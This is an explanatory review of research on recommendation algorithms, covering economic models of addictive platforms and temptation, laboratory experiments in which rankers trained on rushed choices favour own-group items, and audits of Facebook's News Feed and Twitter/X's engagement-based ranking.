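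Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how every type of user behaves. Real users have to guess an item's worth, which probably makes it harder for them to steer the algorithm. Organised campaigns can also backfire. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group that promotes content by giving it high ratings where honest ratings would be zero. If the platform profits from total engagement, the campaign increases its profit, even when the group means it as a protest, whereas withholding engagement reduces it.

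### Platforms that exploit temptation on purpose

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that earn money from users' attention and choose how addictive to be, without assuming that they have good intentions. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but makes each further minute harder to give up once users have joined. Users know this before they join. Ichihashi and Kim motivate the model with a person whose long-run self decides whether to join and whose short-run selves decide how long to stay, much like the division between system 2 and system 1.

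In their numerical example, a user who spends attention t on a service of addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(t − d) and has an attention cost of 0.5t. With a single platform and plenty of free time, the user spends t = d + 0.69, which leaves a surplus of 0.153 − 0.5d. At d = 0, the user spends 0.69 units of attention. A profit-seeking monopolist raises d to 0.307, where attention reaches 1 and the surplus falls to zero. The well-meaning platform described by Kleinberg and colleagues reached the same result by mistake when it made its feed as moreish as users would tolerate. Evidence that users gain almost nothing from a service therefore would not show whether its owners had misunderstood or exploited them. What the owners did after learning about it would be more revealing.

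Competition has mixed effects. Solving the same example for one and two platforms, with different limits on the user's total attention, gives these results:

| Attention available | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Addictiveness 0, surplus 0.151 | Addictiveness 0.070, surplus 0.112 |
| 1.0 | Addictiveness 0.307, surplus 0 | Addictiveness 0.163, surplus 0.072 |

When attention is scarce, a monopolist gains nothing by making its platform addictive because it already has all of the user's attention, whereas two competing platforms use addictiveness to take time from each other. Competition instead limits how addictive both platforms are when attention is plentiful, because the user can threaten to leave one for the other.

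A legal limit on total screen time works well against a monopolist. In the example, capping attention at 0.69 reduces addictiveness to zero and gives the user the full surplus of 0.153. With several platforms, the limit can reduce addictiveness but never eliminates it. Users can't get the same benefit by limiting themselves individually, because one person's limit doesn't change how the platform designs its service. Subscriptions also remove the incentive to make a service addictive, since the fee doesn't depend on how long people stay, but a monopolist sets the fee high enough to take the whole surplus. Ichihashi and Kim show that when at least two platforms compete for a fixed amount of attention, users do better with free, addictive services than with paid ones that are not addictive.

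### Independent items and time spent elsewhere

The formulas for the two-part session assume that each item hooks system 1 independently of the last. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that a session uses up only a tiny part of the available content, so the hundredth item comes from much the same pool as the first. But moods persist from one item to the next. Suppose a user is alert on half of all evenings, with p at 0.5, and tired on the other half, with p at 0.9. The average overrun is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 items, but putting the average p of 0.7 into the formula gives only 2.3. If susceptibility varies from evening to evening, a calculation from averages will understate the overrun, perhaps by a lot, and most of it will fall on the bad evenings.

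The model also treats W as fixed and assumes that users who leave spend their time well. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) allows the alternatives to be tempting too. Each option has an enrichment value and a temptation value, and people choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. For example, one author rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, then watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

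Say a user puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation. A documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2 scores 4.8. If the alternative is scrolling through another app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8 and so scores 5.2, the user scrolls. A comedy with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 scores 5.6, so recommending it gains the user 4 units of enrichment. If the alternative is instead revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, it scores 4.6. Both the comedy and the documentary would then draw the user away from something better, so it is best to recommend nothing. A platform that made itself less tempting would help the user when the alternative is revising, but might send the user to a worse app when the alternative is scrolling.

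### Habits and rational addiction

In the two-part model, p, q and v are the same on every visit, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. Economists' best-known model of habit is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988). In a harmful addiction, past consumption makes a person worse off today but also makes a further dose more valuable. Ichihashi and Kim use a simple version in which t hours on a platform feel like t − dh, where h is earlier use and d is the strength of the habit. If h is one hour and d is 0.5, the user needs an hour and a half to get what one hour used to provide.

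The addicts in Becker and Murphy's model foresee all this and follow one consistent plan. They may be unhappy and wish their circumstances were different, but their heavy use is not a mistake, so it is correct for a platform to treat it as a preference. On this theory, designers who make a service more habit-forming may still do harm, but not by misinterpreting people's choices.

Whether people want to restrict themselves is a better test of the two theories than whether they quit suddenly, because strong rational addictions can also end abruptly. Someone with a consistent plan has no use for an app that locks their phone, since they already expect to do what they planned. Mira would pay $3 at noon for such a lock, so she does not fit the theory of rational addiction. When people buy locks or set limits, this is evidence that rational addiction does not fully explain their behaviour, but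 it is weak evidence about users who never look for such tools.

### Users who do not see it coming

The two-part model assumes that system 2 can foresee how a session will go and avoids any session it expects to regret. Users may therefore get less than the platform could have given them, but they are never worse off than they would be without it. Suppose instead that a user believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, with the other values as before. The user expects 6 items and a gain of 4, but gets 14 items and a loss of 4. A platform can then keep raising p without losing the user, at least until experience corrects the belief. For people to be better off without the app, a model must include this kind of mistaken forecast or let sessions start without system 2's approval. Kleinberg and colleagues mention posts that friends share through other services, which can draw someone into a session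 they never decided to start.

System 2 may not always control the decision to open an app. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes research that treats notifications and app icons as cues that trigger automatic use. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time, the highest failure rate of any temptation. But some users do anticipate their self-control problems. *SwitchTube* also presents a version of YouTube that lets people switch between interfaces with more and fewer temptations, and identifies four situations in which switching helped. Many people probably have partial foresight, in that they know they use apps for longer than they intend but underestimate by how much.

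Users may also learn from experience instead of looking ahead. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, study an app that maximises revenue and whose users return more or less often depending on how satisfied they were with past sessions. Such an app has a reason to give up some revenue now to keep users satisfied, even though they don't make forecasts. When users who leave are harder to win back, the app's revenue falls, but total engagement can rise because the app does more to keep users satisfied. This gives people without foresight some protection, provided that bad sessions make them dissatisfied with the app. People who blame their own lack of willpower may keep coming back.

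### Whose utility the models count

The two-part model gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment. Once system 2 has had enough, every further item counts as a loss of W. Suppose that each item in the overrun brings 0.5 units of enjoyment that ought to count. At p = 5/6, the user's net benefit is then 2.5 units instead of zero. If the items are worth as much as the time they take, moreishness does the user no harm. We cannot work out from the mathematics how much such enjoyment is worth.

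Some psychologists also reject the idea of two competing systems. *Before You Scroll Again* treats self-control as the result of a single running valuation of the reward, the effort, and whatever the person is giving up. Overuse can still occur without two competing systems. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) simulates users who make one calculation before each post. They continue if their interest in the last post is at least β times the cost of viewing the next one. The cost rises with the square of how far they have scrolled, and a β below 1 means they underweight it. If all posts are equally interesting, a user with β = 0.5 scrolls about 41% further than one with β = 1 and loses about 29% of the benefit the feed could have provided. If β falls to a third, the benefit disappears. These losses exist only if the full cost is the right one to count. Someone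 who thinks people's judgement in the moment is correct would set β to 1 by definition and find no overuse in the same scrolling.

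## Laboratory experiments: algorithms trained on rushed choices

In the models of self-control, people's quick reactions differ from their considered choices, and a platform records a mixture of the two. Agan and colleagues hurried some people in a laboratory, gave others plenty of time, and trained one program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. They studied prejudice instead of overuse. They expected people in a hurry to favour their own group more strongly, and the program trained on hurried choices to show the same bias.

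### From bias to clicks

In their model, a person goes down a list and decides whether to click on each item. Let u be the item's utility, meaning how much the person would want it on reflection. Let g be 1 if someone from an out-group posted the item and 0 if someone from the person's own group did. The bias b is larger when people choose fast. Then

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

Suppose u = 1. The person clicks on an own-group item 73% of the time. If the same item comes from the out-group, the click rate is 71% in a slow setting with b = 0.1 and 65% in a fast one with b = 0.4. The person values all these items equally, but a program that treats clicks as preferences will underestimate how much they value out-group items, and by more with data from the fast setting.

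The formula lowers clicks on out-group items only when utility is positive. With u = −1 and b = 0.4, the click rate is 27% for own-group items and 35% for out-group items, because the bias shrinks dislike as well as liking. In this formula any click rate below 50% implies a negative u, and in the experiments people chose only 13% to 19% of the films they saw. Subtracting a penalty from u would avoid the problem. With u = −1.5 and a penalty of 0.2, for example, the click rate falls from 18% to 15%. The rest of the argument assumes only that bias lowers clicks on out-group items, and lowers them more when people choose fast.

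### How averaging and ranking enlarge a small gap

A ranking program has to predict how a new post will do from how similar posts have done on average. Agan and colleagues point out that this can bias the feeds of people who are not biased themselves. Suppose four users in ten click on 20% of own-group posts but only 10% of out-group posts, while the other six click on 20% of both. If the program cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, it predicts 20% for every own-group post and 16% for every out-group post, so it ranks out-group posts lower even for the six unbiased users.

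Averaging can also make a small gap between groups matter more, because it removes most of the other differences between posts. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Features that the program can observe typically move a post's click rate up or down by about one point, and everything else moves it by about five. A random own-group post therefore has a higher actual click rate than a random out-group post 56% of the time. The predictions leave out the five-point variation, so the own-group post has the higher predicted rate 76% of the time. In a list of 42 posts, ranking by predictions instead of actual click rates would widen the average distance between the groups from about 2 places to about 11. If the program could observe only the group, it would rank every own-group post above every out-group post.

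This kind of amplification should be weaker when a program has richer data, because the program can distinguish posts in more ways. Commercial feeds have far more data than any laboratory, but they can also use it to work out who belongs to which group.

### The film experiments

Agan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants chose four films from a set of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a real review and an invented recommender, such as "Amanda A.", whose name suggested a race and a gender. A computer assigned the names at random, so films recommended by someone from the participant's own group were on average as good as the rest.

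Roughly half the participants were rushed. They had five minutes, were told that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a slower clock. The first experiment had 981 participants (992 according to the paper's summary table), with a racial mix close to that of the United States. The second had 753 participants, all white men, to make it simpler to define the out-group.

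The definition of the out-group was still rather narrow. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender, so for a white man the out-group contained only women whose names suggested that they were not white. If he avoided films recommended by Black men, this would not have counted as a bias against the out-group. Out-group recommenders suggested about 15% of the films that participants saw in the second experiment.

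The researchers then trained two random forests for each experiment, one on rushed choices and one on unrushed ones. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The forests had ten inputs, including the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and recommender. Each forest learned from the choices of 70% of the participants in its condition. Both then ranked films for the same remaining participants, so any difference between the rankings had to come from the training.

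The paper's regression table gives these results:

| Own-group advantage | Unrushed | Rushed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices (percentage points) | 0.9 | 3.0 | +2.1 |
| Experiment 1, trained ranker (places) | 1.0 | 2.7 | +1.7 |
| Experiment 2, people's choices (percentage points) | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Experiment 2, trained ranker (places) | 1.9 | 3.3 | +1.4 |

In their text, Agan and colleagues report slightly different figures for people's choices in the first experiment than in their table, 1.4 points when unrushed and 3.1 when rushed. The discrepancy matters a little, because they describe the 1.4 points as weakly significant, whereas the 0.9 points in the table are indistinguishable from zero. With either set of figures, rushing roughly doubled or tripled the preference. Most of the change came from out-group films, which participants chose 18.2% of the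 time when unrushed and 16.4% when rushed, while the rate for own-group films hardly changed.

The second experiment did not reproduce this result. The own-group preference was not significant with or without rushing, and it was slightly smaller with rushing. The samples are too small to establish that white men respond differently from everyone else. A precision-weighted average of the two experiments suggests that rushing adds 1.1 points to the own-group preference (95% interval −0.4 to 2.6). The interval includes zero, so an effect of rushing on people's choices is plausible but unproven.

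The rankers seem to tell a clearer story, because they favoured own-group films significantly in all four cases, and more strongly after rushed training. Agan and colleagues argue that averaging makes bias easier to detect by removing noise, so that a ranker can reveal a bias too faint to find in the choices themselves. In their simulation with 1,000 posts, a test for a gap between the groups gives an average p-value of 0.030 on raw clicks and 0.002 on predictions. (A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The paper's text describes these two columns the wrong way round.)

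But averaging removes noise from the predictions without removing it from the estimated gap between the groups. If own-group films do slightly better in the training data by chance, the program's prediction for every own-group film will include that difference, and a test across thousands of predictions will find a very consistent gap. If the simulation had 1,000 posts and no true gap, the test on predictions would still come out significant about 70% of the time. Trying the ranker on new participants does not help, because the program's predictions for them include the same chance difference.

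The second experiment shows that a ranker can favour one group even when the choices it learned from show no detectable preference. This matters because users would see the skewed list whatever its origin. The experiment is much weaker evidence that rushing caused the larger skew, because rushed participants showed no more bias than unrushed ones. The random forest might have picked up a real bias among some participants that the overall average hides, or it might have amplified a chance pattern. Shuffling the recommenders' names in the data and retraining the ranker many times would show how large a gap arises by chance. Chance patterns of this kind would have little effect on a commercial system trained on billions of clicks, but a small real bias would still separate the groups.

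### Choosing from a biased list

A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a ranker's list. Agan and colleagues recruited 757 more white men and rushed all of them. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them ordered by the ranker trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. This ranker put own-group films 8.3 places higher on average, about the same effect as a film being in the participant's favourite genre. It had previously produced a gap of 3.3 places, and it is unclear why the gap was so much wider this time.

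Participants favoured own-group films by a statistically insignificant 0.8 or 0.9 points with the random list. The advantage with the ranked list was 3.6 points according to the paper's text and 4.3 according to its regression table. Out-group films made up 18% of the films chosen from the random list and 11% of those chosen from the ranked one. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because people choose out-group items less often when they see them, and the ranker also makes those items harder to find.

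This could happen without participants becoming more prejudiced. People scan a list from the top, and these participants looked at only 27 or 28 of the 42 films on average, so even an unprejudiced person would have chosen more own-group films from the ranked list. Only participants with the ranked list were told that it was in order of "what we think you'd like most", which may also have encouraged them to pick from the top. The experiment is good evidence that a skewed ranking skews choices, but it did not test whether training the ranker on unrushed choices would have produced a fairer outcome, because no third group received a list from such a ranker.

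It also doesn't show how much the choosers lost. The names were random and told participants nothing about the films, so a participant who followed them might have passed over a better match. The out-group recommenders are the more obvious losers. Participants rated their satisfaction with their films after choosing, which would measure their own loss more directly, but the results tables cover only what they saw, what they chose and how long they took.

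### What a countdown clock changes

The stakes were low, but the choices were not entirely hypothetical, since participants received a link to watch one of the films they had chosen. 72% clicked on it, though nobody could check whether they watched the film. Low stakes may suit the experiment, since little depends on a single click in a feed either.

The time pressure was a less convincing imitation of a feed. In the first experiment, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average, leaving more than a minute to spare, while unrushed participants took 5.7 of their 15 minutes. Both groups looked at about 26 films, so the rushed group spent roughly 9 seconds per film and the unrushed group 13. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes an experiment with much stronger pressure. People had a limit of seven seconds per decision and took 3.9 seconds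 on average, compared with 10.4 when told to wait. The weak time pressure in the film experiments could explain their weak result, in which case they understate the bias in data from real scrolling. Some participants did find the clock stressful, though, and one compared it to a video game.

Independent evidence supports the idea that people favour their own group when rushed. Maeda and Hashimoto (2020), in *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, put people into artificial groups and had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by holding back but both do better if both cooperate. Players contributed more to members of their own group when they decided intuitively, but not when the researchers made them deliberate, whether about the other person's feelings or about the best strategy.

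Other results on time pressure have been less stable. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, people who had to decide in about a second made generous choices 36.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for people with more time. The difference was highly statistically significant but did not appear in either of two replications. Time pressure can also make choices more erratic without biasing them in a particular direction. In the experiment with the seven-second limit, 18% of choices under pressure were inconsistent with the researchers' model of preferences, compared with 13% of the slower choices. Random errors like these would mostly average out in a large training set.

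Even if time pressure reliably changed people's choices, that would not prove they were acting automatically. The experiments in *The Games We Play* suggest that people short of time change which information they look for first. They prioritized their own payoffs when dividing money with someone who had no say, but paid more attention to the other person's payoffs when that person could reject the offer. They were also more likely to decide without looking at both people's payoffs. A rushed participant in the film task might similarly read the name, skip the review, and deliberately base their choice on what they had read.

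Participants may have used the name as a clue to whether they would like the film, and Agan and colleagues cite surveys in which tastes in film differ by race and gender. They reply that such a clue should have mattered in the unrushed condition too. This reply is not decisive, because a weak clue counts for more when people have less else to go on, just as group membership counts for more in a ranker with few other inputs. If participants reasoned this way, their rushed choices were less informed, and their unrushed choices are still a better guide to what they wanted. But the remedy would be to give people more information when they choose, which might not slow them down.

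A larger follow-up could settle some of this. Agan and colleagues registered it in May 2025 as a single experiment with 1,600 participants. By July they had changed it to two experiments of 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute limit for the rushed group and one with a one-minute limit, because they did not know how fast people must go before they feel stressed or act automatically. The experiments were due to run in July 2025, but no results are public, and the registry entry lists neither data nor a paper.

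The researchers planned each experiment to detect a difference of 2.1 points between the rushed and unrushed preferences, the estimate from the first experiment. If the true difference is nearer the combined estimate of 1.1 points, an experiment of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it, assuming they planned for the usual 80% chance of detecting 2.1. A null result in the five-minute experiment would therefore be weak evidence against an effect. The one-minute experiment is more informative, since greater time pressure should produce a larger effect if the theory is right.

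### The dispute over automaticity

Agan and colleagues measure how automatic people's behaviour is by drawing on work by the psychologist John Bargh, who in 1994 discussed automaticity in terms of awareness, intention, efficiency and control. These need not occur together, since someone can decide quickly and still know exactly why. Bargh is also associated with one of the best-known failures in psychology, which has made some people sceptical of the whole idea of automaticity.

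In 1996, Bargh and two colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. This is an example of priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects what people do next. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that the two original experiments had 30 students each and found very large differences, of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. It also reports that Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found no slowing in 2012, when they used a larger sample and an objective measure of speed. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

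*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined a much larger body of work, 351 studies, and found an average priming effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which survived several corrections for journals' tendency to publish successes. But Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies in the same collection, whose researchers had committed to a plan in advance, averaged only 0.02. The second figure deserves more weight because preregistration makes failures harder to hide, whereas statistical corrections rely on guesses about the missing failures.

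*Against Automaticity*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Literal Banana, extends the criticism to nudges, the placebo effect and most cognitive biases, and calls them all "not real". Scott Alexander replied in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that the walking study is debunked but argues that the core findings about biases have replicated well. People are more averse to losses than attracted to equal gains. In a list of religious words, most people unscramble "OGD" as "god" and never notice "dog". In data on 13 million New York taxi rides, the tips that the card machine suggested changed what passengers paid.

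Alexander compares biases to optical illusions, which are real and sometimes strong but seldom mislead anyone in daily life. The strongest illusions rarely occur in natural scenes, and people long ago learned to correct for those that matter, such as mirages. By the same reasoning, people have had many generations to learn about impulsiveness and procrastination. He says there may be exceptions in unnatural pursuits such as investing, which people have had less time to learn about. A feed seems more likely to be an exception than the stock market, because it is newer and its designers keep whichever version gets the most response.

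The film experiments do not depend on the kind of priming Bargh studied, because the recommender's name was part of what participants were choosing between. Its influence is therefore far less surprising than that of a stray word on someone's walking speed. A computer ran the sessions, so the experimenters' expectations cannot explain the results. But like the early priming studies, the film experiments had too few participants to measure the effect reliably, and the second attempt to find it in people's choices failed.

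## Audits of working feeds: Facebook and Twitter

In an audit, researchers, usually from outside the company, record what a working system shows people and compare it with a benchmark. They rarely see the code or training data, so they judge the system by its output. A common benchmark is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes one of the largest such comparisons, in which Twitter's own staff and academic partners randomly assigned about two million users to a reverse-chronological feed. They found that the ranking algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. This shows that the ranking changed what people saw, but not whether they wanted the change. Researchers have to ask users to learn that, and one audit of Facebook and one of Twitter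 did so post by post.

### News Feed and People You May Know

Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook systems that probably learn from different kinds of behaviour, because they could not rush Facebook's users as they had the participants in their film experiments. News Feed ranks posts, and users can react to a post with one tap. People You May Know suggests new friends, and adding a friend is a rarer decision with more at stake. If people favour their own group more when they act quickly, News Feed should show more of that bias than People You May Know.

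To check that people treat posts and friend suggestions differently, the researchers asked 300 people how they decide whether to react to a post and whether to add a suggested friend. The questions covered mental effort, gut reactions, how easily people could explain their decision and how many seconds it took. People reported deliberating more about friends than about posts on all nine measures, by 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, and by 0.22 on a combined index. The difference is modest, and it relies on people describing behaviour they may be barely aware of.

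The US audit ran from March to October 2020. In video calls, 662 users shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feed, excluding advertisements. They rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while an interviewer noted the apparent race of each person who posted. Then 436 of them went through 60 friend suggestions in the same way. The participants were 27 years old on average, and about two thirds were women. In India the researchers repeated the audit with about 200 young people recruited through colleges, and defined groups by religion instead of race.

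The table shows how many places higher each system ranked people from the user's own group when users rated the posts equally or were equally familiar with the suggestions. The 95% intervals follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Own-group advantage (places) | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| US, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
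| India | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

In the US, a post ranked 1.69 places higher for each standard deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see it. Having an author of the user's own race raised a post's rank about as much as a 0.7 standard deviation increase. Own-group posts had a 19.2% chance of appearing among the first ten, compared with 16.9% for out-group posts. In India, this chance hardly differed between the groups.

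American users rated own-group and out-group posts almost identically, so adjusting for their ratings leaves the gap at about 1.2 places. Careless rating therefore cannot explain the gap, although ratings that all erred in the same direction could.

The evidence that News Feed favoured people's own group is stronger than the evidence that People You May Know did not. The two systems clearly differ in the original US sample, but after reweighting, the interval for friend suggestions is wide enough to include the News Feed estimate, and in India the two intervals overlap considerably. Own-group and out-group suggestions had nearly the same average position, even without adjusting for familiarity. However, the researchers asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not whether they wanted to befriend them, so it is unknown whether those positions matched what users wanted.

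### Other explanations for the Facebook gap

Relatives usually share a person's race, and Facebook may rank their posts highly for good reason, so family ties could explain the own-group advantage. Agan and colleagues tested this with 120 users who also reported how they knew each poster. Among posts by people outside the family, the advantage was 1.16 places, almost the same as before.

This does not account for close friends, because the published analysis separates only family from everyone else, even though the same users rated how well they knew each poster. If people comment mostly on their closest friends' posts, and those friends tend to share their race, a program that tracked closeness would produce the same gap without any quick prejudice. However, people presumably want to see their close friends' news, so if same-race friends were much closer, users should have rated their posts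 higher, and they did not.

Users may also have given answers that made them look good, since they were rating posts in front of an interviewer. The researchers reply that they never told participants the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They add that users would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts to hide a preference, but users might have hidden it by adding a point to their rating of every post from someone of another race. The researchers also argue that a wish to look good should have affected answers about friend suggestions equally. But those answers were about familiarity, and people have little reason to flatter themselves about that.

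The most serious problem is that the two systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, out-group suggestions had slightly more friends in common with the user than own-group suggestions did (24 compared with 22). If the program relies heavily on mutual friends, it would rank out-group suggestions higher regardless of how quickly users chose. With only two systems to compare, any difference between them could explain the results. The audit is consistent with the theory that quick choices are more biased, but evidence for the theory still has to come mainly from experiments that vary only the speed of choice.

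### The double penalty

Agan and colleagues also looked on Facebook for the "double penalty" from their film experiments, in which a biased ranking adds to people's own bias. Posts from the user's own group made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their News Feed, and 59.9% of the ten posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The researchers interpret this to mean that the ranking shows people more posts from their own group than they want, and that people's quick reactions then favor their own group even more.

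These percentages are hard to compare, because News Feed also contains posts from companies, which belong to neither group. Own-group posts were 60.1% of all posts by people, so the 44.7% and 50.5% seem to count company posts in the total. Own-group posts made up about 63% of the posts by people in the first ten. If nearly all the posts that users reacted to came from people, then 59.9% is no higher than the share they were shown, and there is no second penalty.

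The first penalty also looks different once companies are separated out. Assuming 60 posts per user, the paper's counts imply roughly these shares:

| Source of post | All 60 posts | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| Own-group people | 43% | 50% |
| Out-group people | 29% | 29% |
| Companies | 28% | 21% |

News Feed gave own-group friends more places at the top of the page, mainly at the expense of companies. Out-group friends kept about the share they would have had in a random order, so News Feed was not clearing their posts from the top, though the phrase "double penalty" might suggest it was. They still lost out relative to own-group friends, even though users did not want posts from own-group friends any more than posts from out-group friends.

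### Twitter's ranked feed and the newest tweets

People often choose the material that critics blame on an algorithm. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, after many observers had blamed YouTube's recommendations. To separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with the newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

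806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds (Milli, Carroll and colleagues 2023, an earlier version of the paper). The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

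Ranking by engagement increased the anger expressed in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and their partisanship and hostility toward the other political side by 0.24 each. A standard deviation here is the typical difference between users' averages for the newest tweets in their feeds, so ranking increased the anger in a user's feed by about half that difference. Non-political tweets counted as zero for partisanship and hostility, so any rise in the number of political tweets would account for part of those two increases. After reading the ranked tweets, readers felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and angrier (by 0.27), but also slightly happier (by 0.12).

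Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted in politics, though not in the feed as a whole. An audit that reported only the overall figure would have missed the problem with political tweets.

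The comparison has some weaknesses. Twitter's ranked feed can include tweets from strangers, but the newest-tweets feed cannot, so part of the difference may come from who wrote the tweets and not from how Twitter ranked them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. The timing was also unusual, because three days into the study the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to show people Elon Musk's tweets first.

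A feed of the newest posts can also be biased, because people don't always choose carefully which accounts to follow. Earlier rankings influence whom they discover and follow, and they may keep following accounts out of inertia. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a field experiment on Facebook in which users were prompted to choose their news pages actively. The pages they followed then moved closer to their stated preferences.

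### A feed simulated from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets only by what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The feed kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with the tweets Twitter's ranking chose, these expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

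The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. In effect, people who said what they wanted asked for more tweets that agreed with them. The simulated feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about the other side.

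The available tweets limited how much the simulated feed could change. The two lists of ten shared 2.35 tweets on average, which left about 18 to choose from, so the feed could discard only about eight. About half of the pool had already come through Twitter's engagement ranking, which may have left few civil tweets from the other side. Another version of the simulated feed broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding tweets from the reader's own side, and it never overruled a stated preference. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so a designer has considerable room to pursue a second goal.

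*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a small study, suggests that people might choose less one-sidedly if asked differently. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 assembled a news feed for an imaginary person and aimed for diversity as well as accuracy. But people may have better intentions when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is between what people say and what they do, because the researchers excluded people who showed no gap, although there were only four.

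The simulated feed does not fit easily with the theory that own-group bias comes from quick choices. People's stated preferences showed no racial or religious favouritism on Facebook, but they favoured people's own political side on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case slowing people down would not remove it. Another possibility is that people will tell a researcher that they dislike hearing from the other party but not that they dislike hearing from another race, which would make the Facebook ratings less trustworthy than they look.

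Nobody used the simulated feed, so it can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or kept coming back. Answering that takes live tests of re-ranked feeds, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). The same person also rated each tweet for how it made them feel and for whether they wanted more like it. Someone irritated by a tweet would probably rate it low on both, which would make some of the improvement in mood almost automatic.

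### Values and replies on X

Twitter became X in July 2023 and has changed its ranking since. In the most thorough later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the 715 American users mentioned at the start. They collected feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. They then estimated which values the ranking promoted among posts from followed accounts, avoiding the problem of strangers' posts in the earlier audit.

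They compared the results with each user's own values, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted did not, with an average of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. The evidence that the feed worked against users' values is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users as a whole.

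People's values are also a less direct measure of what they want from a feed than their ratings of individual posts. Someone may care about kindness and still open X for football scores. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which participants chose the values they wanted their feed to promote. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. This suggests that engagement ranking neither promotes nor demotes posts that express the values people choose.

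Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in what users did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to posts to argue with them, and X weights replies heavily. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore be shown more of them and reply to those too.

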